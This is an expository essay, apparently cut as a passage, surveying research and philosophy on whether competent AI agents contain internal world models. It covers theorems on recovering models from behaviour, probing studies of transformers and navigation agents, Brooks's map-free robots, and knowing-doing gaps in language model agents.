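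For rare events, the error the bound allows is large relative to the probability being estimated. If a door opens once in a hundred attempts, a perfect agent's choices about ten attempts determine that probability only to within about 0.03, which is three times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very competent over short stretches and contain nothing about unusual accidents, which may be what people most want to ask it about.

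Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions. When they tested the best-trained agents with short goals, the recovered probabilities were off by 0.066 on average. With much longer goals, the error fell to 0.031. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked.

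However, these agents planned with an explicit model that they had learned from their wandering. The experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model known to be there. Running the procedure on agents trained without an explicit model would have been more informative.

### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no such model if all its goals concern the next step. Suppose an agent in the hall can push the door or kick it, and only has to choose whichever is more likely to open it at once. It will push if pushing works 70 per cent of the time and kicking 40 per cent, but also if the figures are 3 and 2 per cent. Its choice therefore shows which action is more likely to work, but not how likely either one is to work.

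Their proof uses an even simpler case, in which every action leads to the same results with the same probabilities. Every choice is then equally good, whatever those probabilities are, so no procedure can recover them from the agent's choices.

For an immediate goal, a ranking of actions is enough, because the agent doesn't have to weigh one chain of events against another. For longer goals, it has to compare, for example, two attempts at a sticking door with five attempts at a loose one, so it needs to know how large the probabilities are.

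### Are the goals just disguised questions?

One objection is that the examiner's goals are odd, since few agents ever need to make a door open at most six times in ten. Offering an agent that choice is very close to asking it how often the door opens, so it isn't surprising that the number can be worked out from a perfect set of answers. On this view, the theorem applies to agents that are good at betting on their environment, which takes much more than being good at getting around in it. A person might have an excellent feel for a sticking door and still bet badly on ten attempts, because the arithmetic is hard.

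Richens and colleagues concede part of this. An agent that knows its environment but plans badly could violate their assumption, and their procedure might then miss what the agent knows. But ordinary tasks do contain bets. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine itself, through a series of steps that might each fail, or look for an engineer, who might not be there. A robot that chooses well in many situations like this has to compare probabilities, although its choices might reveal them only roughly.

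Several papers extended the result in 2026 and made it clearer how much depends on the choice of goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allowed agents to choose at random. The proof then requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always does at least half as well as the best agent while revealing nothing. Cifuentes also showed that simpler pairs of goals, such as a run of successes against a run of failures, are enough if the agent doesn't randomise.

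Cifuentes' other extension shows that the result still holds when the agent can't see which state it is in, even if every state looks the same. This is possible because the best policy for these goals is to make the right first choice and then move at random until the required attempts have happened. The agent may achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has. So an agent can "contain a model" in the theorem's sense without ever knowing where it is. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it wouldn't have to know the hidden layout at all.

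*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent do well on average over a set of goals. If the environment is partly hidden, yes-or-no bets may not recover the probabilities. For example, an agent would bet that a door will open whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. To tell these apart, the examiner can offer the agent a choice between betting on the door and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning, then vary that chance until the agent switches.

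Nayebi also proved that success can require memory. Suppose two corridors look identical, but going east leads to the kitchen nine times in ten from one and one time in ten from the other. An agent that remembers how it got there can bet correctly on whether going east will lead to the kitchen, and win 90 per cent of the time. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the corridors has to bet the same way in both, so it averages 50 per cent. Good results therefore show that the agent's memory separates the two corridors, but not whether it makes distinctions that none of its tasks depend on. Nayebi concludes that the structure an agent must have depends on the set of tasks.

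Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, reached a similar conclusion in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) for agents that take instructions in ordinary language. They proved that an agent that reliably does what a set of instructions intends must have a partial model, covering the situations and actions that matter for those instructions. For example, a robot arm that can pick up any uncovered block on a table must contain information about what happens when it grasps one, but it need not contain any about what happens if somebody tilts the table.

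This claim is more believable than the original, because no real agent is competent at every goal up to some great depth. But it is less useful to someone who wants to question an agent about situations it has never faced.

### What "contains" means

The proof requires competence at only some goals. For the sticking door, it needs only the agent's choices for the different values of *k*. An agent's policy for these goals could therefore be a table with the entry "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 6, and "at most *k*" from 7 on. The examiner can recover 0.7 from this agent, so in the theorem's sense it contains a model of the door. But the number 0.7 appears nowhere in the table, and the agent couldn't use the table to decide whether to avoid the door and go through the bedroom instead.

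In one respect, "contains a model" means more than "behaves as if it had one". Economists and philosophers have long had theorems showing that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways behaves as if she had particular beliefs and preferences. Richens and colleagues note that one can fit such beliefs and preferences even to an agent that chooses at random and has learned nothing. Their own procedure recovers the environment's actual probabilities. An agent whose choices reveal all 64 entries for the flat can't have got them right by luck, so information about the flat must have reached the policy through training or through a programmer.

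But this establishes only that the information is there. Richens and colleagues say that they have not shown that an agent uses the model to plan, and that they make no deeper claims about what it knows. The conference version of their paper was called *General agents need world models* (2025), which could suggest that the agent relies on a model to do its work. The title now has "contain" instead of "need", which is closer to what they proved.

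They also describe a variant in which the agent has a model, possibly a wrong one, and makes choices that are good according to that model. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model, including its mistakes. This would be more helpful for finding out what an agent believes, but it assumes that the agent has a model.

Even a perfect recovered model would leave some questions unanswered. Suppose a light and a fan in the kitchen always come on together. An agent can achieve every goal involving them without containing any information about whether the light triggers the fan or the reverse, because both arrangements give the same probabilities. If asked to explain how the kitchen works, the agent might not have the information to do so.

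The theorem therefore supports an inference from behaviour to an internal model, if "internal model" means information that is somewhere in the agent. It does not support the further inference that the agent can report this model, since it applies equally to a robot that can only output motor commands. The examiner produces the written model, and she needs a list of the possible states and actions before she starts. A language model agent could both choose between the bets and say how often it thinks the door opens, but the proof does not imply that the two answers would agree.

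### Maps inside neural networks

Researchers had been looking for models inside neural networks for some years before the theorem. Unlike the examiner, they read the activations directly. They have mostly looked for the current state of the environment, such as where things are, whereas the theorem concerns what happens when the agent acts.

The best-known early example is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues described in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to her own colour. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million games, written only as lists of moves such as "E3, D3". They never gave it the board or the rules, but it learned to continue a game with a legal move more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

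A probe with a small hidden layer could read the contents of the board from the model's activations, with errors on under 2 per cent of squares. A simpler linear probe was wrong on about 20 per cent. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found the reason later that year, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network represented each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes worked well when trained to detect that distinction. A probe can therefore fail because the researcher is looking for the wrong feature.

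Li and colleagues then altered the activations so that the probe would read a different colour on one square. The model's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which couldn't have appeared in training. The result is much stronger evidence than the probe alone, because it shows that the network used this information to predict moves.

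In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Erik Wijmans and colleagues studied agents that learned by acting, rather than from records of games as Othello-GPT did. They trained neural networks to reach a given point in simulated houses, such as five metres ahead and three to the left. The agents could sense only their own movement. They reached the target about 95 per cent of the time in houses they had never been in, largely by bumping into walls and following them.

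After one agent had finished its journey, Wijmans and colleagues gave its memory to a second agent and trained that agent to make the same journey. The second agent took shortcuts, skipping detours the first had made, so the memory held information about the layout of the house and not just a list of past moves. The researchers could also decode a rough floor plan from the memory. The agents kept little record of places they had entered by mistake and backed out of, which fits Nayebi's later argument that memory only has to preserve what the task requires.

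These blind agents could not have drawn the floor plan themselves, so Wijmans and colleagues had to train another network to extract it. In Piaget's terms, the agents had mastered the layout only in action.

### Chess concepts that people could learn

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to turn what AlphaZero had learned into something people could use. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves.

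They took positions where the search preferred one line of play to another and compared the network's activations along the two lines. For each set of positions, they found a pattern of activations that was stronger along the preferred line and treated it as a candidate concept. They removed candidates that already seemed common in human games. To test whether each concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of the network on examples and checked whether it then chose AlphaZero's moves in new positions.

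Four grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with this unusual kind of puzzle.

The concepts had no names, and neither AlphaZero nor the researchers defined them for the players. The players learned from examples and had to supply any description in words themselves. This shows that people can discover some of what an agent has learned even if it can't report anything, but doing so required access to the network's activations, a second network to act as a student, and some of the best chess players in the world.

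### A coarse map in a language model agent

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal map of the environment in an agent that can also use language. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, cross grids of between 7 × 7 and 15 × 15 cells, some open and some full of walls. At each step the model received the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing, and chose to move up, down, left or right. It chose the best available move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent of the time on the largest.

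The researchers recorded activations just before the model began to reason and trained probes to predict what was in each cell. A probe with a hidden layer was about 70 per cent accurate overall and 76 per cent accurate on 11 × 11 grids, where a linear probe reached only 39 per cent. The resulting maps usually marked the agent and the goal in roughly the right place, often in several cells at once, but missed many walls. The single most likely cell for the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps from the true one.

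Accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent after the model had reasoned. Over the same period, a decoder's accuracy at predicting the model's next move from its activations rose from 42 to 66 per cent.

To test whether the agent used this map, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on the decoded maps and found that 82.5 per cent of the agent's moves were among them. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58 per cent were correct on the decoded one. They conclude that many of the agent's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal.

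This evidence is suggestive but open to doubt. On an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so some mistakes would fit a blurred map by chance. The agent's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded one, which is odd if the decoded map was guiding it. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate positions, but more candidates would make a match more likely whether or not this explanation is right.

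They also tried the kind of test that had worked on Othello-GPT, replacing activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing the activations in a single layer, at the places where the probes had decoded the map, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or immediately before it answers. Replacing everything the network computes about the grid is almost the same as showing it a different grid, so this does not show that the decoded map mattered.

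The model had the entire grid in its prompt at every step and could have looked up what it needed there. The probes could therefore have picked up traces of the text that the network never used. The blind agents, by contrast, had to remember what they had bumped into or do without that information.

A successful probe may reveal little about a model's performance. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested small language models on multiple-choice questions about layouts, such as where A is in relation to C if A is left of B and B is above C. Linear probes recovered the relative positions about equally well in two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, accounting for 37 and 38 per cent of the variation. Yet Qwen2.5-7B answered 49 per cent of the English questions correctly, while Llama-3-8B answered 4 per cent correctly.

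Llama's score of 4 per cent is so low that the model may often have failed to give its answer in the required form, in which case the problem was reporting the layout rather than working it out. In both models the information was strongest in the middle layers and had faded by the last ones, which produce the answer. An and colleagues report that altering the activations could change the models' answers, so some of the information had an effect, but they found that it was only weakly connected to the final choice.

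## The view that competent behaviour can do without a map

A table of good enough choices already contains a model of the environment, in the sense that Richens and colleagues use the term. Other writers, considering much the same table, question why we should suppose that the agent also has a map if the table gets it where it needs to go. Philosophers debated this question about people before roboticists took it up for machines.

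### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the idea that people act intelligently by first considering a fact or rule and then applying it. Suppose a chess player considers the maxim that one should castle early. She can do this well or badly, since she might call to mind a maxim that is irrelevant to the position. If every intelligent act required considering a fact first, she would first have to consider a fact about which maxim to consider, and before that another fact, and so on, so she could never make an intelligent move. Chess players do make intelligent moves, so some intelligent acts don't depend on considering a fact first.

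The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes the philosopher Carl Ginet's reply to Ryle's regress. Someone who leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing acts on her knowledge that this opens the door, but she need not formulate that fact in her mind or out loud. The regress therefore shows only that people can use what they know without stopping to consider it. Ryle may have wanted to show no more than that, since, according to the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he used "knowing that" to mean consulting recipes and other instructions to guide what one does.

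Ryle also argued that skill takes more than knowing facts, because nobody could turn a stupid chess player into a clever one just by telling him some set of truths.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, knowing how to swim means knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for you to swim. One objection is that an instructor could point at a swimmer and truthfully tell you, "That is a way you could swim", and you still couldn't swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that you must grasp the fact in a practical way, not just as an onlooker. Critics find this notion obscure or suspect that it presupposes the know-how it should explain. Alva Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, replied that Stanley and Williamson had given no reason to take their proposal seriously.

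Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, it doesn't follow that people can put what they know into words. One of Piaget's five-year-olds could know that the way she crawls is a way to crawl, and show it by crawling and saying "like this". The theory doesn't require her to say which hand moves with which knee.

The regress implies that some part of any agent, including a machine, has to act without consulting anything. The map user in the four-room flat needed a search procedure as well as its list of doors. If that procedure had to look up how to search in a further list, and so on, the map user would never leave the hall. The regress doesn't show how much of the rest of an agent is a map, which has to be determined for each agent.

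### Robots without a central map

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, left out the central map for practical reasons. Robots of the time usually turned their sensor readings into a model of the room, planned a path through the model, and then moved. An error at any stage spoiled every later stage. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1985) proposed building a robot's abilities in layers instead. Each layer connected sensors to motors and had to work before the next was added.

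The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things. It treated each sonar echo as a push away from the object that caused it, added up the pushes, and drove the robot in the resulting direction. The second layer made the robot wander by choosing a new heading every so often, while the first kept steering it around obstacles. The third sent it to explore. Brooks assigned map building and route planning to the fourth layer. A higher layer could override the ones below, but they kept running, so a robot whose upper layers failed would still avoid obstacles.

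A later robot from his laboratory, Herbert, built by Jonathan Connell, collected empty drink cans from people's desks. The part that drove Herbert up to a can sent no message to the arm, which began to reach whenever the wheels stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something came between its fingers. Anybody watching would have said Herbert knew where the can was and had a plan for getting it.

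In his best-known paper, *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks wrote that such a robot has no central representation except the one an observer mistakenly attributes to it, and that it is better to "use the world as its own model". He did allow robots to store some information. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his later complaint that critics had misread him, and that he allowed "representations which are partial models of the world".

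The world is a good model of itself only where the robot can sense it. A robot with no memory can't choose between two corridors based on what lies at the far end of each. Herbert also managed without a map partly because Connell, who designed it, knew that cans stand upright on desks and that a robot that has stopped in front of one is probably within reach of it.

### Taxi directions

Brooks could check that his robots had no central map because he had written their layers by hand. When a network learns from examples, researchers have to examine it to find out what it contains. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues tried to do this for transformers that give taxi directions. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most language models.

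The researchers represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street, and took pickup and drop-off points from real taxi rides there. They computed routes between these points and wrote each as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "N, NE, E". One set contained 2.9 million routes, each the shortest possible. A second contained 31 million routes that were the shortest after random changes to the length of each street, as if traffic had slowed some of them. A third contained 91 million random walks. The researchers trained transformers on each set to predict the next direction, without giving them a map.

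By the usual standards, the results were excellent. The models' top prediction for the next turn was legal nearly 100 per cent of the time. For starts and destinations that had not been paired in training, the models produced a legal route in 96 to 99 per cent of cases, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. A probe on that model's activations identified the taxi's current intersection with 91 per cent accuracy.

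Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map that the directions implied. They gave the random-walk model 6,400 pairs of start and destination, and wrote a program that traced its routes and added a street only when no existing one would fit. The resulting map had streets that supposedly ran north-west but pointed east, and streets that would have needed flyovers to cross the others. To check whether a few random errors could have caused this, they put errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's own. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan than the model's map did.

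They also forced the taxis to make detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one, always leaving some way to reach the destination. The table gives the percentage of rides that were still valid:

| Probability of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
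| Trained on altered shortest routes | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes in training averaged just under 40 turns. If the test rides were similar in length, nearly a third of them would include a detour at the 1 per cent setting. About that share failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a ride fail.

This kind of detour differs from the locked door in the flat because the streets stay the same and only the taxi ends up somewhere unexpected. It is a fair test of the models trained on shortest routes, whose training data included no taxis wandering off course, but a weaker test of the random-walk model, which was trained on aimless turns.

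### Two routes to the same corner

Checking a model's moves one at a time is a poor way to find out whether it has the right map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

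They therefore proposed two measures that look further ahead. Imagine streets in a grid. One taxi drives north and then east, and another drives east and then north. They are now at the same corner, and if they are going to the same place, any continuation that is legal for one is legal for the other. Suppose the model accepts "north, north" as a continuation of the first route but not of the second. It is then treating one corner as two. Sequence compression measures how often a model avoids this mistake. (The researchers counted a continuation as accepted if the model gave every turn in it a probability above 1 per cent.)

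Suppose a third taxi drives north twice and reaches a corner where it can also go north or east, but where going east twice would put it in the river. A model that accepts "east, east" from both this corner and the earlier one has merged two places into one. Sequence distinction measures how well a model keeps different places apart. Its recall is the share of the real differences between two places that the model reproduces, and its precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

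The models trained on the two kinds of shortest route scored 0.10 and 0.05 on compression, and 0.20 and 0.24 on the recall part of distinction. The random-walk model distinguished places almost perfectly but scored only 0.50 on compression.

Language models of the time had similar trouble with puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating completely. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave inconsistent answers about what could still be true, and its compression score was 0.21.

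### Looking inside the taxi models

Some of the random-walk model's trouble came from too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the same random walks for six passes instead of one. An ordinary transformer then scored 0.65 on compression, and 85 per cent of its rides were valid with detours at three-quarters of the turns. When they also trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state, the figures rose to 0.71 and 95 per cent. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better handling of detours with another training method, though with detours at only one turn in a hundred.

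Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) posed a more serious challenge in *World Modeling in Transformers*, where they found a map in the activations of the original random-walk model. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activations at least nine times in ten. A probe given the activations and a possible turn could usually predict the next intersection, and was right 89 per cent of the time for starting points left out of its training.

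They also showed that the model used this information. They altered the activations to move the taxi, in effect, from one corner to another where a different turn led to the destination. The model then chose the right turn for the new corner in 93 per cent of 200 test cases, against 8 per cent when they moved the taxi to a random corner.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the absurd city implied by the model's directions to the way the network stores intersections. It packs about 4,500 of them into a small part of its activations, so their patterns overlap. Usually the pattern for the taxi's true intersection is by far the strongest. After many turns, with the destination still far away, that pattern fades and the pattern for another intersection can take over. The model then picks a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. In one test, positions at least 60 moves into a ride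 with at least 20 still to go made up only about 5 per cent of all positions, but they accounted for 57 per cent of the rides that left the street network. Such positions hardly occurred in training.

This also changes what the compression score means. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that met at the same corner. The model's activations indicated the correct corner for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. In those 94, the model correctly represented that the routes met but lost track of its position somewhere along the continuation.

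When the researchers kept strengthening the pattern for the true corner during the ride, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Success in their version of the detour test, which forces the least likely legal turn, rose from 63 to 72 per cent. The model still failed 28 per cent of the time, so losing its place may not be its only problem. Still, a test based on behaviour had made a model with a good map look as if it had none, which is the reverse of the mistake Brooks warned about.

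The map-free view fits the models trained on shortest routes much better. Beckmann and colleagues could read the taxi's position reliably for only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections in those two models, and their probe for streets was right 24 and 12 per cent of the time. They did find a kind of compass, a pattern that gives the direction of the destination and steers the taxi towards it. These models nearly always found a legal route, but their performance collapsed after a detour, so their competence may have consisted of a compass plus many local habits.

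I would be surprised if a compass alone could find the shortest route 97 per cent of the time, however.

Vafa and colleagues' own probe had also located the taxi 91 per cent of the time in one of these models, which is hard to reconcile with the 13 per cent. However, the two figures measure different things. The 91 per cent is an average over positions on rides, which gives busy corners more weight, while the 13 per cent is a share of all intersections. A probe can also miss information stored in an unexpected form, as happened with Othello, so the case for "no map" is strong but not conclusive.

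### Orbits without gravity

Planetary orbits are a similar test, because astronomers could predict them before anyone could explain them. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect.

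They then trained the model further, on a small number of examples, to output the force on each planet. A model that had learned something like Newton's mechanics should have needed only a few examples to do this. Newton's force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers searched for the formula that best fitted the model's answers, and got a different one for each sample of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When they gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

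This shows that good predictions don't require Newton's law, but it doesn't show that the network had no model of any kind. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way the original study had divided space into 7,000 strips in each direction, so that the network had to learn which strips were neighbours. They used exact coordinates instead, and added noise in training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

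When Liu and colleagues gave their network a planet's last 100 positions, its activations encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. When they gave it only the last two, its activations encoded the force almost perfectly. The network that encoded the ellipse, as in Kepler's account of orbits, made better predictions than the one that encoded the force, as in Newton's. Liu and colleagues used a single sun of fixed mass. They also read the activations without altering them, so they didn't show that either network relied on the quantities it encoded.

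They also point out that the second network doesn't output Newton's equations. A person has to already know about force to look for it in the network.

### What a description would be worth

Suppose the model trained on shortest routes could answer questions in English, and someone asked it to describe the streets around Times Square. If it has no internal map, its failure to answer would come from lacking a map rather than from being unable to access one. The same may have been true of the children Piaget studied who could walk to school but couldn't lay out the route.

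If the model described the streets fluently and correctly, the description would have to come from something other than its driving, such as guidebooks in its training text. Like the rule follower's floor plan, the description would then not help predict what the taxi would do after a wrong turn. The model could also try to work out the streets by simulating a few thousand rides and noting where they led. The result would reflect its own driving, but it might well resemble the absurd map that Vafa and colleagues drew.

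Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested something close to this situation. They gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet and a few values of the force on it, and asked for the remaining force values. The models mostly did badly, although their training text must have contained Newton's law many times. The researchers hadn't told the models that the numbers were forces, so the result is weak evidence that the models couldn't apply the law.

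Unlike the two taxi models, the random-walk model has a map, so if it couldn't describe Manhattan, that would be a failure to access the map. If the taxi models couldn't describe Manhattan either, their failure would look the same.

### Narrow and general competence

None of this contradicts the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which covers only agents that do well at every goal up to some depth. The models trained on shortest routes had one kind of goal, and they were competent only while they stayed on a sensible route. With a detour at half the turns, their success rate was zero, so the theorem implies nothing about them under those conditions.

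The comparison between the taxi models gives some support to the opposing view, since the model with the widest experience was the one with the map. It also had far more data, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. The model trained on altered shortest routes was just as large and had 31 million routes, over ten times as many as the first, yet it had hardly any map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. A network trained on games of random legal moves handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed at once.

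So the two views may describe different agents. They would give different predictions for an agent that succeeds at a very wide range of tasks. To test them, a researcher could change one fact by closing a street, let the agent run into the barrier once, and then send it on hundreds of journeys that used to go that way, from starting points all over the city. If all its journeys rely on one map, they should all change, as the map user's routes did when it crossed one door off its list. If it relies on many separate habits, it should avoid the street on journeys like the one where it met the barrier and keep driving into the barrier on the rest. A broadly competent agent that behaved in the second way would be the best evidence yet that even general competence can do without a map.

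## The view that language models reverse the child's order

A child may walk to school for years before she can describe the route. A language model has processed many descriptions of streets, warehouses and games before anyone connects it to a program that lets it act in one. If the skill that comes first is also the stronger one, a model's typical mistake should be the opposite of a child's, in that it describes the correct action but then fails to take it.

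Researchers say an agent has a knowing-doing gap when it states the right answer or method and then acts against it. The rule follower in the four-room flat had this gap after a programmer gave it a floor plan. It answered every question correctly and still walked into the locked door. If language models often behave like this, an agent's good description of an environment is weak evidence that it will act well there.

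Several recent studies report this kind of gap, but they measure different things under the same name. Some of the failures they describe look more like ordinary reasoning mistakes.

### Working out the right button and pressing another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used a simple game in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. A player has 50 presses on a set of coloured buttons to collect as much reward as she can. Each button gives a random reward around its own average, which she doesn't know. She has to choose between the button that has done best so far and others that might be better.

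A standard method called UCB (for "upper confidence bound") gives each button a score. In its usual form the score is

*x̄* + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *x̄* is the button's average reward so far, *n* is the number of times the player has pressed it, and *t* is the number of presses of all buttons. Suppose that after 20 presses she has pressed red 15 times, for an average of 0.6, and blue twice, for an average of 0.3. Red scores 0.6 + 0.63 = 1.23 and blue scores 0.3 + 1.73 = 2.03, so she should press blue. A button she has never tried has an infinite score, so the method tries every button once before it settles on any.

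Over 64 games, Schmied and colleagues asked Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 27B to write out the UCB method, calculate the scores, and then act on them. They counted the model as "knowing" what to do if the button it calculated to have the highest score really did have the highest score. They called its action optimal if it pressed that button, and greedy if it instead pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried.

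The model's working was right 87 per cent of the time. When it was right, the model still made the greedy choice in 58 per cent of cases and the optimal one in only 21 per cent. (The paper's introduction gives 64 per cent for the greedy choices.) The model wrote the calculation and the choice in one continuous text, so the right answer was already in the text when it chose.

Under these definitions, the greedy choice and the optimal choice are the same if the model has already tried the highest-scoring button. Every greedy mistake was therefore a failure to try a new button. The 58 per cent may reflect a single tendency to avoid untried buttons, repeated many times in each game, and not a general inability to act on a calculation. In the same paper, the model did almost as well as UCB when the researchers made it try every button at the start, which supports this reading.

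They then trained two smaller versions of Gemma 2 by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earned more reward more likely. After training, both collected more reward in the button game, and the smallest tried more of the buttons. At noughts and crosses, the smallest model's average score against an opponent that moved at random rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 means winning every game.

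Schmied and colleagues conclude in their abstract that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap. That is plausible, but their main results show that the trained models played better, not that their choices matched their written calculations more closely. They had also measured the gap in a 27B model, which was not among those they trained with reinforcement learning. Nor does good play require written calculations. When they trained a model to copy a UCB player, it did about as well as that player whether or not the examples included calculations.

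### Walking into a wall

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for the gap in a task closer to navigation. They tested gpt-oss-20b, the model whose blurred maps Arghal and colleagues had decoded, on a 9 × 9 grid in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step they gave the model the whole grid as text and told it whether it had the key, but gave it no record of its earlier moves. The 200 runs contained 3,194 decisions.

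A bad move might come from a wrong picture of the situation, from odd preferences about where to go, or from a failure to act on either. To separate these, Okcu and colleagues estimated two things. Probes on the activations gave a probability *q*(*s*) for each state *s*, meaning a position together with whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open. A second procedure looked for the values *g*(*s*) that would best explain the model's moves, supposing that it tends to move to states it values more. If *T*(*s*, *a*) is the state that action *a* leads to from *s*, the belief-action gap for a chosen action *a* is

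*R* = max over *a*′ of Σₛ *q*(*s*) *g*(*T*(*s*, *a*′)) − Σₛ *q*(*s*) *g*(*T*(*s*, *a*))

The gap is the average value of the best available move minus the average value of the move the agent made, with both averages weighted by the probabilities from the probes. Suppose the probes give a 70 per cent chance that the agent is in cell A and a 30 per cent chance that it is in cell B. Going up would reach a cell worth 2 if the agent is in A and 0 if it is in B, an average of 1.4. Going right would reach a cell worth 1 in either case. If the agent goes right, the gap is 1.4 minus 1, or 0.4.

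The researchers separate this from the effect of uncertainty. An agent that knew exactly where it was could go up from A and right from B, averaging 1.7, so uncertainty accounts for another 0.3.

The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. A clearer picture of the grid doesn't seem to explain the improvement. In states the probes weren't trained on, the decoded position was within one step of the true one 96 per cent of the time before reasoning, but only 61 per cent afterwards. Over all 3,194 decisions, the cost of uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314.

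These figures depend on the value estimates, which are poor. On states left out of the fitting, the estimates predicted 29 per cent of the immediate moves and 45 per cent of the moves after reasoning, while a random guess among the four directions would be right 25 per cent of the time. If the estimates don't capture the model's goal, its moves will look inconsistent even if they are consistent. The gap may have fallen partly because the estimates fit better after reasoning.

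The belief-action gap also compares moves with activations, so it doesn't measure what the model would report. To test that, Okcu and colleagues showed the model the same grid again and asked it questions such as whether the cell to its left was a wall. They examined 13 decisions, most of them picked because something had gone wrong. In three of them the model had walked into a wall, and each time it correctly answered that the direction it had chosen was blocked.

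Three hand-picked cases show that this can happen, but not how often. The question also directs the model to one cell, which it can look up in the grid but may never have checked when choosing a move.

In a larger part of the study, the researchers interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning, made it pick a move, and asked it six questions about its current situation. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with at least one of the six answers changing from right to wrong or the reverse. The preference moved from a best move to a worse one in 161 cases, and all six answers stayed right in 66 of them. So the model often went wrong with the relevant facts available to it, though a mistaken fact might have contributed in the other 95 cases.

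The model's written reasoning strongly affected its moves. When Okcu and colleagues gave it the opening of its reasoning from a different position, it put a probability of 60 to 67 per cent on the move that went with that reasoning, and only 13 to 17 per cent on the move it had originally made from its current position. This makes it hard to maintain that a language model's actions are independent of its words.

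### Right diagnosis, wrong order

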